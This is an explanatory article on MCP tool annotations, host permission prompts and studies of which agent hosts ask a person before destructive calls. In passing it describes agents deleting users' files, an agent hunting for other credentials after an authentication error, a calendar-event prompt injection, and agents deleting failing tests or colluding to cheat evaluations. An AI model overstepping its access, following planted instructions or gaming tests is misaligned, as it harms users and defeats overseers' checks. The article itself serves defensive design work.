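# Labelling AI agents' tools as read-only or destructive, and asking a person before the agent acts

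## How agents act through tools, and why some actions wait for permission

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. It requests an operation, such as reading a file, sending an email or querying a database, receives the result, and requests the next one. Some operations only look something up, but others delete, overwrite, pay or publish, and mistakes with these can be hard to undo. A common precaution is to label each tool with what it can do (a tool annotation) and to have the application that runs the agent ask a person before a risky call goes through (a permission prompt). Tool annotations are used mainly in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which applications connect models to tools that other people supply.

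### From a request to a deleted file

In an example from the Model Context Protocol project's blog, a user types "clean up old files" into an AI application, and the agent chooses a tool named `delete_file`.

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot delete anything on its own. The application that the user has open sends the conversation to the model, reads the output, and acts on any tool request in it. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), this application is called the host. The protocol's documentation gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an example.

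The tools mostly come from other programs, which MCP calls servers. One server might offer operations on local files, another on a company's email. A server can run on the same laptop as the host. The host communicates with servers through components that Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls clients, and it can run several clients at once. People who write about MCP often say "client" when they mean the whole host.

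Work starts with a list. The host sends a `tools/list` message, and the server replies with an entry for every tool it offers. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which is part of the current specification, an entry contains a name, a description, a schema for the arguments that the tool accepts, and optionally the annotations. The host puts the names and descriptions in front of the model along with the user's request. From there the clean-up might run like this:

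1. The model outputs a request for `list_files` with the name of a folder. The host forwards it to the server in a `tools/call` message, and the server returns file names and dates.
2. The host adds the list to the conversation and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a request for `delete_file` with the argument `reports/budget-2023.xlsx`.
3. The host forwards that request too. The server deletes the file and returns a line of text to confirm it.
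4. The host runs the model again, and the loop continues until the model outputs a closing message to the user instead of another request.

Each of these requests is a tool call, which names an operation and gives its arguments. The specification says that when a call fails, the host should pass the error to the model so that it can adjust the request and retry. An agent therefore treats an obstacle as another result to work around, which is useful when a date is in the wrong format but less useful when someone put the obstacle there deliberately.

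Between steps 2 and 3, nothing has happened to the disk yet. There is only a piece of text naming an operation and a file, and the host, which is ordinary software, can decline to forward it. The permission prompt comes at this point and halts the call until a person allows or refuses it. In the blog's version, the host shows a dialog listing what the agent is about to delete. Because the check runs in the host's own code, it works even if the model gets everything wrong, as long as the model has no other route to the disk.

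In practice, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves the host's developers to decide which tool calls wait for a person's approval, because its documentation makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's decisions. Under the specification, a person SHOULD always be able to deny a tool call, and the host SHOULD show the user a call's arguments before sending it. In internet standards, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation, not a requirement.

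A server can also ask the user a question in the middle of a call, using what MCP calls elicitation. In the announcement of the July 2026 specification from Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says the company plans to use elicitation to confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data. That question comes from the tool's supplier, who knows what the tool does, whereas the host's prompt is based only on what the supplier has disclosed.

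### What MCP is and how far it has spread

Anthropic published MCP as an open standard in November 2024. Anthropic's stated reason was that every new data source needed its own custom connection to every AI system (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). Ten applications and fifty services could need up to 500 connectors. With MCP, each application implements the protocol once and each service offers one server, so the total falls to sixty pieces of software.

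The protocol has not belonged to Anthropic alone since December 2025, when it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare all backed the July 2026 version. Developers build MCP hosts and servers with libraries called software development kits. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 700 million downloads of these kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a little over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since automated build systems download the same package repeatedly.

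MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). OpenAI was widening ChatGPT's support for MCP during that period, so some of the rise reflects new access rather than heavier use by the same people. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory listed over 950 servers in July, and that millions of people used them every day.

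Tools can also act on a wider range of things than before, and some wrong calls can now do more than spoil a document. Soria Parra and Delimarsky's examples include servers for 3D modelling and video editing, and one that directs robots, from robot dogs to industrial machines. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announces a coming integration with Carta for drafting and issuing company equity.

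The people who write the host have usually never met the people who write the server, and a user combines the two. The host's developers have not read the code behind `delete_file`, and they could not review every tool that their users might connect. They can let the host guess what a tool does from its name and description, which are free text. Or the server can fill in MCP's tool annotations, which are a few yes-or-no fields that software can read directly. These fields indicate whether the tool only reads, whether it may make destructive changes, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties.

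Hosts also have tools of their own. Claude Code's ability to run commands on the user's machine is one of the most powerful in common use. Claude Code's developers know what their built-in tools do and can write rules for them directly, so labels are needed most for tools from third parties.

### How an agent comes to do damage

A side effect is a change in the world that the task did not call for. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports a clear case, in which an agent asked to renumber pages also destroyed a year of lecture notes. Side effects are harder to identify when the task is "clean up old files", because the user wants files deleted and the harm comes from deleting the wrong ones. PCWPlus' *Egy AI-ügynök törölt 700 GB-nyi fontos adatot* reported such a case in September 2026, in which the developer Sebastien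 Guillemot asked an agent to clear up what other agents had left behind, and it deleted 700 gigabytes of important data.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* traces dangerous actions to four causes.

The agent may misread the task or its surroundings. In September 2026, an agent rebuilding a test environment mistook Windows junctions, which point to folders elsewhere, for ordinary folders. It followed them into a developer's working files and deleted about 48,000 files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The deletion took just over 100 seconds, according to the headline of the original report, Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026). Someone watching would have had little chance to work out what was going wrong and intervene, which is one reason to ask for permission before the tool call runs.

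An agent may understand the user's goal but go beyond what the user authorised. One agent in Anthropic's incident log hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and considers it hard to catch because it looks like sensible problem-solving.

An attacker may mislead an agent through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content the agent will read so that it follows them as if they came from the user. This works because language models cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from planted ones. Researchers cited by the Model Context Protocol blog hid such instructions in a calendar event's description to attack an agent that could both read the calendar and run code.

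Finally, the agent may pursue a goal of its own. For example, an agent trying to get a good test score could delete the failing tests and describe this as cleanup. When Anthropic described auto mode, it wrote that it did not currently see this kind of misalignment in practice. SC Media UK has since carried a report of 1,200 OpenAI agents colluding to cheat on evaluations, so that assessment now looks dated.

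The four causes need different remedies. A better understanding of file systems won't stop an attacker, and filtering out planted text won't make an agent less overzealous. But all four end in a tool call, so blocking the call prevents the damage whatever the cause. Anthropic draws the same conclusion about its own defences. In all four cases, the agent's own judgement is also a poor choice for the only check. The agent that deleted 48,000 files was mistaken about what it was deleting. An instruction to "ask if unsure" helps only when the agent has doubts, and an agent that is under an attacker's influence or has something to hide may not ask. There is therefore a good case for a check outside the model, in which a person decides whether the action goes ahead.

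### The argument for asking first

Having the host ask the user about every call would be the safest policy in theory, but it would be unbearable for some tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of asking ChatGPT to help prepare for a meeting, which may involve checking the calendar, finding Slack messages and emails, and reading documents in Google Drive. The user would have to approve at least four calls before getting an answer, even though all of them only read data. If the host never asked, `delete_file` would run as freely as `list_files`. Labels are meant to let the host ask only where it matters.

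Spelled out, the case for the scheme has four premises:

1. Tools carry true labels.
2. The labels capture what makes an action harmful.
3. The host asks a person because of them.
4. The person decides well.

If all four hold, the scheme stops harmful actions before they take effect, at a tolerable cost in interruptions.

The second premise requires that harmful calls carry a label that triggers a question and that most harmless calls do not. Otherwise, harmful calls go ahead without a question or the interruptions return. Every step of the argument has to hold, as the clean-up example shows. If the server labels `delete_file` as read-only, the host might not ask before running it. If the label is accurate but the same for a temporary file and the only copy of a thesis, the host cannot use it to tell which deletion matters. Even a perfect label has no effect if the host ignores labels or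 the user has switched the prompts off. When the dialog does appear, the user can still click "allow" without reading the file names, which becomes more likely as the number of questions grows (approval fatigue).

Suppose each of the four premises holds for nine in ten of the harmful calls for which the earlier premises held. The scheme then stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of all harmful calls, or about 66 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real failures will not be so evenly spread. An attacker looks for the premise that is easiest to break and needs to break only one. One failure can also make another more likely. If servers leave their labels off, a cautious host has to ask more often, and the person answering has less attention for each prompt.

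MCP's maintainers do not defend the argument in this strong form. They call the annotations hints, and the specification requires hosts to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A post on the MCP blog suggests sandboxes and network controls for anything that needs a guarantee. But the same post describes confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations today, and a host that skips a prompt because a tool is labelled read-only still relies on at least the first two premises.

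How far each premise holds is largely an empirical question. The following sections test the premises, starting with what the labels mean, and then compare other ways to achieve the same goal: having a model review each action instead of a person, limiting what the agent can reach or making its actions reversible, and teaching agents to avoid side effects.

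## What "read-only", "destructive", "idempotent" and "open-world" mean

A label is useful only if the developer who sets it and the software that reads it use the same definition. MCP's tool annotations, added to the specification in March 2025, consist of a display name and four yes-or-no fields. The fields have short definitions, which classify some common actions, such as sending an email, in ways many people would not expect.

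### The fields and their defaults

The Python library from Model Context Protocol contains the definitions in the schema for the July 2026 specification. In slightly shortened form, they are:

| Field | If true | If false | Default | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify its environment | false | Always |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may perform destructive updates | The tool performs only additive updates | true | Only if `readOnlyHint` is false |
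| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | Repeating a call may have an additional effect | false | Only if `readOnlyHint` is false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | The tool's domain is closed | true | Always |

The `title` annotation is a display name and has no bearing on risk. Since June 2025 tools have had a separate `title` field outside the annotations, and *ToolAnnotations*, a Model Context Protocol page documenting the PHP library, lists the annotation as deprecated for display.

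`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only for tools that are not read-only, because a read-only tool changes nothing, however many times it is called. `openWorldHint` applies to both kinds, because a tool can interact with outside systems without changing them. The schema's example of an open-world tool is a web search, and its example of a closed one is a memory tool, in which an agent keeps notes.

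An operation is idempotent if doing it twice leaves the environment in the same state as doing it once. An idempotent operation can still be destructive. Replacing a file's whole contents is both, while deleting the last line of a file is destructive but not idempotent, because a repeat deletes another line. Additive operations can also be idempotent or not. Repeating a request to create a folder changes nothing, because the folder already exists, but repeating a request to add a row to a database adds a second row.

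In the server's reply to `tools/list`, the entry for `delete_file` could look like this, with the four values that the project's original documentation, *Add documentation for tool annotations* (2025), gives for such a tool:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_file",
  "title": "Delete a file",
  "description": "Deletes one file from the local disk",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
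      "path": { "type": "string", "description": "File to delete" }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

`openWorldHint` is false because the tool works only on the local disk. The annotations are for the host, and according to the original documentation, one of their purposes is to shape the user interface without affecting what the model reads.

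The definitions have not changed since at least April 2025, when the C# library's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, had the same meanings and defaults. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, which lists what is new in the July 2026 specification, has no entry on tool annotations, but one change it lists makes `idempotentHint` more important. If the connection breaks before a reply arrives, the host can no longer resume it and has to send the call again as a new request, without knowing whether the server has already acted. Repeating a `delete_file` call makes no difference, but repeating a call to a tool that pays invoices may pay the supplier twice.

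### Why an unlabelled tool counts as destructive and open-world

Annotations are optional, so each has a default for hosts to use when a tool lacks it. `readOnlyHint` defaults to false, so the tool is subject to `destructiveHint`, which defaults to true. An unlabelled tool therefore counts as destructive. By default, it also counts as open-world and unsafe to repeat. The current edition of Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* phrases each default as an instruction about what clients should assume when a server omits the field.

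A missing label is not evidence that a tool is safe. The tool may be older than the annotations, or its author may never have thought about them. A host that wrongly treats a tool as harmless may lose the user's files, which is worse than asking an unnecessary question about a tool it wrongly treats as destructive. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the defaults are deliberately cautious, and leaving the annotations optional kept servers easy to write.

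The drawback is that the defaults treat every unlabelled tool alike. The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification includes an example tool, `calculate_sum`, that adds two numbers. It has no annotations, so a host that follows the defaults has to treat it as potentially destructive, just like an unlabelled tool that drops a database. Even in MCP's example server, a reference for developers, only one of the 18 tools had annotations until a contributor, olaservo (2026), labelled the rest in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*.

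Setting only some of the fields can also have unintended results. A tool with only `readOnlyHint: false` set still counts as destructive, so a tool that only adds records also needs `destructiveHint: false`. A tool with only `readOnlyHint: true` set still counts as open-world.

When OpenAI reviews apps for ChatGPT, it asks developers to set values explicitly instead of relying on the defaults. In a forum post, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer whose app OpenAI had rejected quotes the reviewers asking for a true or false on every tool, with a justification based on what the tool does. The developer notes that OpenAI's reference requires three of the four fields and leaves `idempotentHint` optional.

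### The precedent in HTTP

The designers of the web faced a similar problem decades earlier. Every request in HTTP, the protocol browsers use, specifies a method. GET fetches a page, POST submits data, PUT stores something at an address, and DELETE removes what is there. The current standard, *RFC 9110* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), defines a method as safe if its meaning is essentially read-only, so the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. GET is safe and idempotent, PUT and DELETE are idempotent but not safe, and POST is not guaranteed to be either.

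These properties let software act without asking anyone. A search engine's crawler can follow every ordinary link on a page, because following a link sends a GET request. A browser that loses its connection can repeat an idempotent request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the web's technical standards, has proposed a method for long search requests. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) defines QUERY as safe and idempotent, unlike POST, so that caching and automatic retries can work.

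`readOnlyHint` corresponds roughly to "safe" in HTTP, and `idempotentHint` to "idempotent". *Add tool annotations* (mattt, 2025) used this correspondence to generate MCP labels automatically from the HTTP methods in a web service's published description. But HTTP has no counterpart to `destructiveHint`. A website may use POST both to add a comment and to wipe an account, so the method isn't enough to determine whether a tool is destructive.

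In May 2005, Google Web Accelerator triggered deletions in web applications because it treated GET requests as safe. The program sped up browsing by sending GET requests for the pages behind a page's links before the user clicked any of them. These requests should have been safe, but many web applications used ordinary links, which send GET requests, for deletion. Users of Backpack, an online organiser from 37signals, noticed their pages disappearing. The accelerator had followed the "delete" links while the users were logged in, and Backpack had treated the requests as the users' own.

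Some of those links had a confirmation question, which a script in the page displayed when the user clicked. The accelerator requested the address directly, without running the script, so nobody saw the question.

The accelerator did what the HTTP standard allowed, and the sites were at fault for putting an unsafe action behind a safe method, but users still lost their data. RFC 9110 now requires a site's owner to disable an unsafe action when a request for it arrives through a safe method. An MCP server that marks a deleting tool as read-only makes the same mistake as those sites, and a host that skips the permission prompt because of the label is in the accelerator's position. MCP's prompts have one advantage over the scripts of 2005, because the host itself holds back the call and software can't bypass the question by skipping a click.

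### Destructive, irreversible, harmful and unauthorised

Calling an action dangerous can mean at least four things, and MCP's label covers only the first of them. Each can occur without the other three:

- An action is destructive, in MCP's sense, if it deletes or overwrites and does not merely add. Suppose that a user asks an agent to replace an outdated paragraph in a document, and the editor keeps every earlier version. The edit is destructive, but the user wanted it and can reverse it.
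- An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state at a reasonable cost. An email that the user dictated, sent to the right person, is irreversible and nothing else on this list.
- An action is harmful if it leaves someone worse off. A user may give the wrong date for an appointment, and the agent may add it to the calendar exactly as instructed. The entry is additive, authorised and easy to remove, but the user may turn up on the wrong day.
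- An action is unauthorised if the person entitled to decide has not permitted it. An agent that creates an empty folder in a colleague's private directory may harm no one and still have no business there.

They also differ in who can judge them. A server's author can see from the code whether a tool deletes anything, but whether a deletion is irreversible may depend on the user's backups, which the author knows nothing about. Harm depends on the particular file or message, and authorisation depends on what the user told the agent, which the server may never receive. A label fixed before the conversation starts therefore cannot show whether an action is harmful or authorised. This favours MCP's narrow definition, because authors can usually tell whether it applies.

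Even so, many ordinary actions do not fit the wording neatly. A literal reading gives these answers:

| Action | Destructive in MCP's sense? | Idempotent? | Can someone undo it? | What harm may depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a file to the trash | Unclear: the file leaves its folder, but its contents survive | Usually | Yes, until someone empties the trash | Whether another program needs the file in its old place |
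| Overwriting a versioned document | Yes | Yes, if the call replaces the whole text | Yes, from the version history | Whether anyone acts on the wrong text first |
| Renaming a project | Strictly yes: the new name replaces the old one | Yes | Yes | Whether links or scripts use the old name |
| Deleting the same record twice | Yes, though the second call changes nothing | Yes | Only from a backup | Whether anyone still needs the record |
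| Deleting a program's temporary files | Yes | Yes | Often unnecessary: the program recreates them | Whether the files really are temporary |
| Appending to a log | No | No | Usually, unless the log forbids deletion | Whether the entry contains a password |
| Sending an email | No: it adds a message | No | No, apart from a brief chance to cancel | The contents and the recipient |
| Paying an invoice | No, if a payment counts as a new entry in the accounts | No, unless the payment service rejects duplicates | Only if the recipient or the bank cooperates | Whether the invoice is genuine |
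| Sharing a file through a public link | No: it adds access | Depends on whether a repeat creates a second link | The link, yes; copies that others have made, no | Who finds the link |
| Fetching messages and marking them as seen | Unclear: the new status replaces the old one | Yes, if no new messages arrive | Yes, by marking them as unread | Whether the user overlooks a message |
| Searching the web for a confidential project name | Not applicable: the search is read-only | Not applicable | No: the search company has received the name | Who can see the search terms |

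Authorisation has no column because in every row it depends on what the user has permitted.

Neither value of `destructiveHint` accurately describes moving a file to the trash. False means the tool performs only additive updates, and moving a file is not an addition. True means the tool may perform destructive updates, although nothing has been lost yet. Renaming a project and changing a task's status raise the same problem. The schema explains "destructive" only by contrast with "additive", and it does not define "additive" or "environment". An author who takes `destructiveHint: false` literally has to mark all these tools as destructive. That is the cautious choice, but it puts renaming a project in the same category as deleting one.

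An idempotent tool can still do harm, as the row about deleting a record twice shows. In *Annotations & input examples*, the web framework Nuxt labels a `delete-user` tool as both destructive and idempotent, because deleting the same user a second time has no additional effect. The first deletion is still serious, and repeating it is safe only if nothing has changed in between. If an agent deletes `draft.txt`, the user saves a new file under that name, and the host then retries the deletion, the new file is deleted too.

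HTTP and MCP treat side effects that the client didn't ask for differently. HTTP defines safety by what the client requests, so a GET request counts as safe even if the server logs it. MCP's `readOnlyHint` concerns what the tool does to its environment. A tool that fetches messages and marks them as seen is therefore not read-only, even if the agent wanted only the text. MCP's C# documentation is stricter, describing read-only tools as ones that "don't create, update, or delete data in any system." Taken literally, this would exclude almost any tool that contacts a web service, since most services log their requests. Tool authors therefore have to disregard some incidental records, but the documentation gives them no threshold. A reasonable test would be whether the user could notice the change and mind it. Marking a message as seen would then count as a change, unlike adding a line to a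 server log.

### Sending and paying only add

The most consequential problem with the wording concerns actions that add something nobody can take back. An email adds a message to the recipient's inbox, and a payment adds an entry to two sets of accounts, but neither has to delete or overwrite a record. The Model Context Protocol blog advises authors to set `destructiveHint: false` on additive operations, so a careful author could put that label on `send_email`. The author could also put it on `pay_invoice`, with slightly more hesitation because a payment reduces a balance, which could be called an overwrite. But if the accounting system stores payments as new entries and calculates the balance from them, a payment is still literally additive.

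*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition of "destructive" than MCP's. It counts a tool as destructive if it can permanently delete or overwrite data, send messages, transfer funds or run any command it is given. The paper's coding guide summarises this as an effect outside the conversation that is hard to undo. A messaging tool can therefore be correctly labelled `destructiveHint: false` under MCP's definition and still count as destructive in the study.

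Developers also use both meanings for the same field. OpenAI tells developers to set `destructiveHint` to true when a tool "can cause irreversible or difficult to reverse outcomes". Under that rule, `send_email` is destructive, and overwriting a document with a full version history arguably is not. Under MCP's wording, both classifications are reversed. OpenAI's submission rules add to the confusion by listing creating, posting and sending alongside deleting as examples of "write or destructive tools". A host can't determine from `destructiveHint: false` which definition the developer used.

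OpenAI's definition better fits the purpose of a permission prompt. A user can repair a bad edit to a versioned document afterwards, so asking first helps little, but a prompt before an email is sent may be the last chance to stop it. The definition's weakness is that people and models have to judge how hard an action is to undo. Yao and colleagues had two language models independently classify 366 tools. The models agreed on whether a tool was destructive for 89 per cent of the tools, and on what kind of confirmation the server required, which they could read from its code, for 95 per cent. The gap is wider when measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.70 for destructiveness and 0.93 for confirmation.

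Two human annotators then checked 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They were sure whether the tool was destructive in 56 cases and agreed with the models in 51 of those. In all five disagreements, the models had classed as destructive an action that the annotators considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Yao and colleagues estimate that excluding such actions would remove about 12 per cent of the tools they had classed as destructive. They did not test MCP's narrower definition in the same way, and the unclear rows in the table suggest that coders would disagree about that definition too.

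The narrow wording wrongly leaves out email and payments, which are clearly irreversible. The difficulty of judging reversibility is a weak reason for leaving them out, because the developer of `send_email` doesn't need to know anything about the user's backups to know that a delivered message can't be recalled.

`openWorldHint` partly fills the gap. An email tool can be additive and still deal with outside parties, so a host can ask a person before running tools that both change something and reach outside. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI is one host that uses the open-world label. But the MCP blog points out that "outside" might mean beyond the user's computer or beyond a company's network, depending on where the server runs. A payment tool inside a company's own accounting system might then carry `openWorldHint: false`, even though the money leaves the company.

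A group of developers at Model Context Protocol is considering whether to standardise more labels. With the existing labels, a host can avoid the ambiguity of "destructive" by asking a person before using any tool that is not marked read-only. The host then asks before sending emails or making payments, however the server's author defined "destructive", but it also asks before creating any folder or calendar entry.

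## How hosts turn labels into prompts, and how often a person is asked

The host receives the labels in the server's reply to `tools/list`, but they make a difference only if the host's code checks them later, when the model requests a call. A few hosts read the labels, some ask a person before every call, and many never ask.

### The decision, step by step

A host that made full use of the labels could handle each tool call like this:

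1. If the user or an administrator has set a standing rule for the tool, follow it.
2. If the user has no reason to trust the server, ignore its labels and go straight to step 5.
3. If the labels are read-only and not destructive, run the call.
4. If the labels are non-destructive and closed-world, run the call.
5. In all other cases, ask a person. If nobody is there to answer, refuse.

`list_files` runs at step 3, and a tool that creates folders on the local disk runs at step 4. The host asks a person before running `delete_file`. It also asks before running `send_email`, even if the tool's author marked it as non-destructive, because email reaches outside parties. It asks before running an unlabelled tool too, because MCP treats such a tool as destructive and open-world by default.

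Steps 3 and 4 are the rule that Yao and colleagues found in Codex CLI's source code. The other steps vary more from host to host.

The trust check in step 2 is the least developed. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, most hosts treat any installed server as trusted and draw no further distinctions. Someone who installs a server because it looks useful therefore also accepts its labels, probably without knowing that it has any. A finer check could let a company believe the labels on servers it runs itself and disregard those on a server that an employee found online.

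Standing rules let a user decide once instead of at every call. In Codex, a user can set a default for a whole server and override it for single tools. An example in OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, a page of the Codex documentation, sets a browser-control server to prompt for every tool except the one that opens a page. Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule blocks a tool in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission checks, and an ask rule forces a prompt even when a classifier is reviewing the other calls.

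Many standing rules start when a user answers a prompt with "always allow" instead of "allow". This saves time, but the user has seen only one set of arguments. For example, approving one email to a colleague is a poor reason to approve all later emails. Codex has a stricter mode, `writes`, which prompts for every tool without a read-only label. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that this mode does not remember approvals, so that one "yes" cannot cover later changes.

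Step 5 requires someone to ask. Developers also run agents from scripts, overnight or on a build server, where a prompt would wait forever. A host is fail-closed if it refuses the call when nobody can answer, and fail-open if it goes ahead. Codex CLI is fail-closed. It refused every deletion Yao and colleagues tried when they ran it without an interactive user. Claude Code also denies calls that need approval in non-interactive runs, unless the developer has set up another way to approve them, such as an allow rule or a script. Crush, a terminal agent, asks before nearly every MCP call when a user is present but approves the calls automatically when none is.

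Failing open, which means running the call when nobody is there to approve it, is hard to justify on safety grounds. The host has already classed the call as needing approval, and a person's absence is no evidence that the call is harmless. The argument for failing open is practical, since an overnight job would otherwise stop at its first write. Allow rules solve that problem better because the developer has to name in advance what may run.

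### What real hosts do

Under their default rules, five approaches give the following results for tools with accurate labels and for one tool with none:

| Tool and labels | Codex CLI, default | Codex CLI, `writes` | VS Code | Gemini CLI | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List files (read-only, closed-world) | Runs | Runs | Runs | Asks | Runs |
| Search the web (read-only, open-world) | Runs | Runs | Runs | Asks | Runs |
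| Create a folder (additive, closed-world) | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks | Runs |
| Send an email (additive, open-world) | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks | Runs |
| Delete a file (destructive, closed-world) | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks | Runs |
| Add two numbers (no labels) | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks | Runs |

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, also skips the prompt for servers that run in a sandbox. Gemini CLI is Google's terminal agent, and Cline is a coding agent that works inside an editor.

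Hosts that read labels can let a web search reveal confidential information. Codex and VS Code would both send a search for a confidential project name without asking the person, because the search tool is correctly labelled read-only. Gemini CLI would ask first, but it would also ask before listing files.

Before February 2026, Codex could run a tool without asking if the tool was labelled both read-only and destructive. The code change *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls (#12353)* made a destructive label always lead to a prompt, and it reversed a unit test that had checked for the opposite. OpenAI has since documented this behaviour in *Agent approvals & security*. Contradictory labels mean that the server's author has made a mistake, and trusting the destructive label adds at most one extra question.

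The function in that change still checked only for explicit signs of danger, so it returned "no approval needed" when a server had left all the fields empty. This is the reverse of MCP's defaults. The later rule in the table checks for explicit signs of safety instead. Both versions use the annotations, but only the later one requires approval for an unlabelled `drop_database`.

A host can also use labels to block tools without asking a person. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a Chinese-language sample of Codex's settings, includes switches that block a connected app's tools if they are labelled destructive or open-world. Both kinds of tool are enabled by default.

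ChatGPT users choose among broader levels: allow reading, allow low-risk actions, or allow everything. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says an action may need review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include invitations, purchases and changes to sharing settings. MCP has no label for sensitive information, so a host that applies this standard needs information beyond the four fields.

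The same host may ask for approval more or less often depending on its mode. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user has to approve most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In another mode, which accepts edits automatically, the agent can run the delete command `rm` on files in the working directory without a prompt. Interactive sessions now start by default in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. In Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode.

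### How common prompts are

Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts, choosing mostly popular ones. The hosts were 25 applications and 16 agent SDKs, which are libraries for building agents. For each host, an AI coding agent read the source code to trace what happens to an ordinary MCP tool call in a fresh interactive installation, or in the simplest documented use of an SDK. A second agent from another company independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for all 20.

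| What happens by default | Applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| The host asks before ordinary calls | 7 | 0 |
| The host decides from the labels | 1 | 0 |
| A classifier decides | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

The study counts VS Code among the seven that ask, although VS Code makes an exception for read-only tools. Codex CLI is the one that decides from labels, and Qwen Code is the one with a classifier. The 16 applications with no approval step include Cline, Goose, LibreChat, Open WebUI and n8n. Three of the 16 have narrower checks, but these miss an ordinary deletion through a server the user has added. LobeHub, for instance, prompts only for blacklisted shell commands and paths to credential files.

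A destructive label changed how only two of the 41 hosts, Codex CLI and Qwen Code, handled a call. The other 39 either always ask or never ask, whatever the label. This seriously weakens the third premise of the argument for asking first, that the host asks a person because of the labels.

Half of the 32 hosts without an approval step are SDKs, which developers use to build their own applications. An SDK's makers can reasonably leave approval to those developers. Seven of the 16 SDKs have a dedicated approval option, which is off by default. Five more have a general hook where a developer can insert a check before a call, and four have neither. Among finished applications, 16 of 25 have no approval step.

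Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, covered far more software in less detail. They ran 46 search queries on GitHub, removed very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars, and had a language model pick out the applications that use MCP servers, which left 1,723. They developed categories by reading 50 applications themselves, then had a second model classify the rest from selected code files. They later checked 30 applications by hand and found that the model's labels were 96.5 per cent accurate.

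Of the 1,714 applications that could be classified on this point, 638 (37.2 per cent) had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. On-off controls were much more common, with 77.2 per cent letting the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance, after which the enabled ones run freely. A fifth of the applications had neither control, so any tool that the model requested would run. In NextChat, for example, the code logs the request and passes it straight to the server. ChatMCP, by contrast, opens a dialog that the user can close only by choosing to allow or cancel.

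Yao and colleagues' comparable figure is 8 of 25 applications, or 32 per cent, if the classifier does not count as an approval step. The two results are close, but Majeed and colleagues asked whether an approval step exists in the code, while Yao and colleagues asked whether a new user would meet it. For example, Majeed and colleagues cite the chat application 5ire as software that asks before each call, but Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. The step may be off in a new installation, or the code may have changed between the two studies.

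Majeed and colleagues' figure could be too high or too low as a guide to what users experience. Some applications may have an approval step that is turned off, which would make the figure too high. But the model may have missed some approval steps, because it looked at no more than 20 files per application for these controls and marked a step as present only when the code clearly showed one. Nearly a third of the sample also consists of developers' testing tools and infrastructure that passes MCP traffic along, where a dialog for an end user might make little sense. Both studies give each piece of software equal weight, however many users it has.

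### When the server asks

Besides the host's own prompt, a server can send the user a question through elicitation. The host displays the question as a form and returns the user's answer to the server, which acts on it or stops. This works only if the host has declared that it supports elicitation. Otherwise, the server has to proceed or refuse without the user's answer, and the MCP specification gives no instruction on which to do.

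Yao and colleagues describe a database server whose tool for dropping a database asks the user to confirm through elicitation. If the host doesn't support elicitation, the tool fails open and drops the database without asking. Cline, LibreChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel neither relay such questions nor prompt before MCP calls by default, so a user who connects the server to any of them will never see the tool's request for confirmation.

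Some server developers let tool calls run without confirmation because they expect the host to ask the user. The developers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned its confirmation off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". That is true of Gemini CLI but not of Cline, and the server cannot detect whether a host has prompted the user. The makers of many hosts and SDKs also leave confirmation to someone else. Each choice can look sensible to the person making it, but together they leave the user with no prompt.

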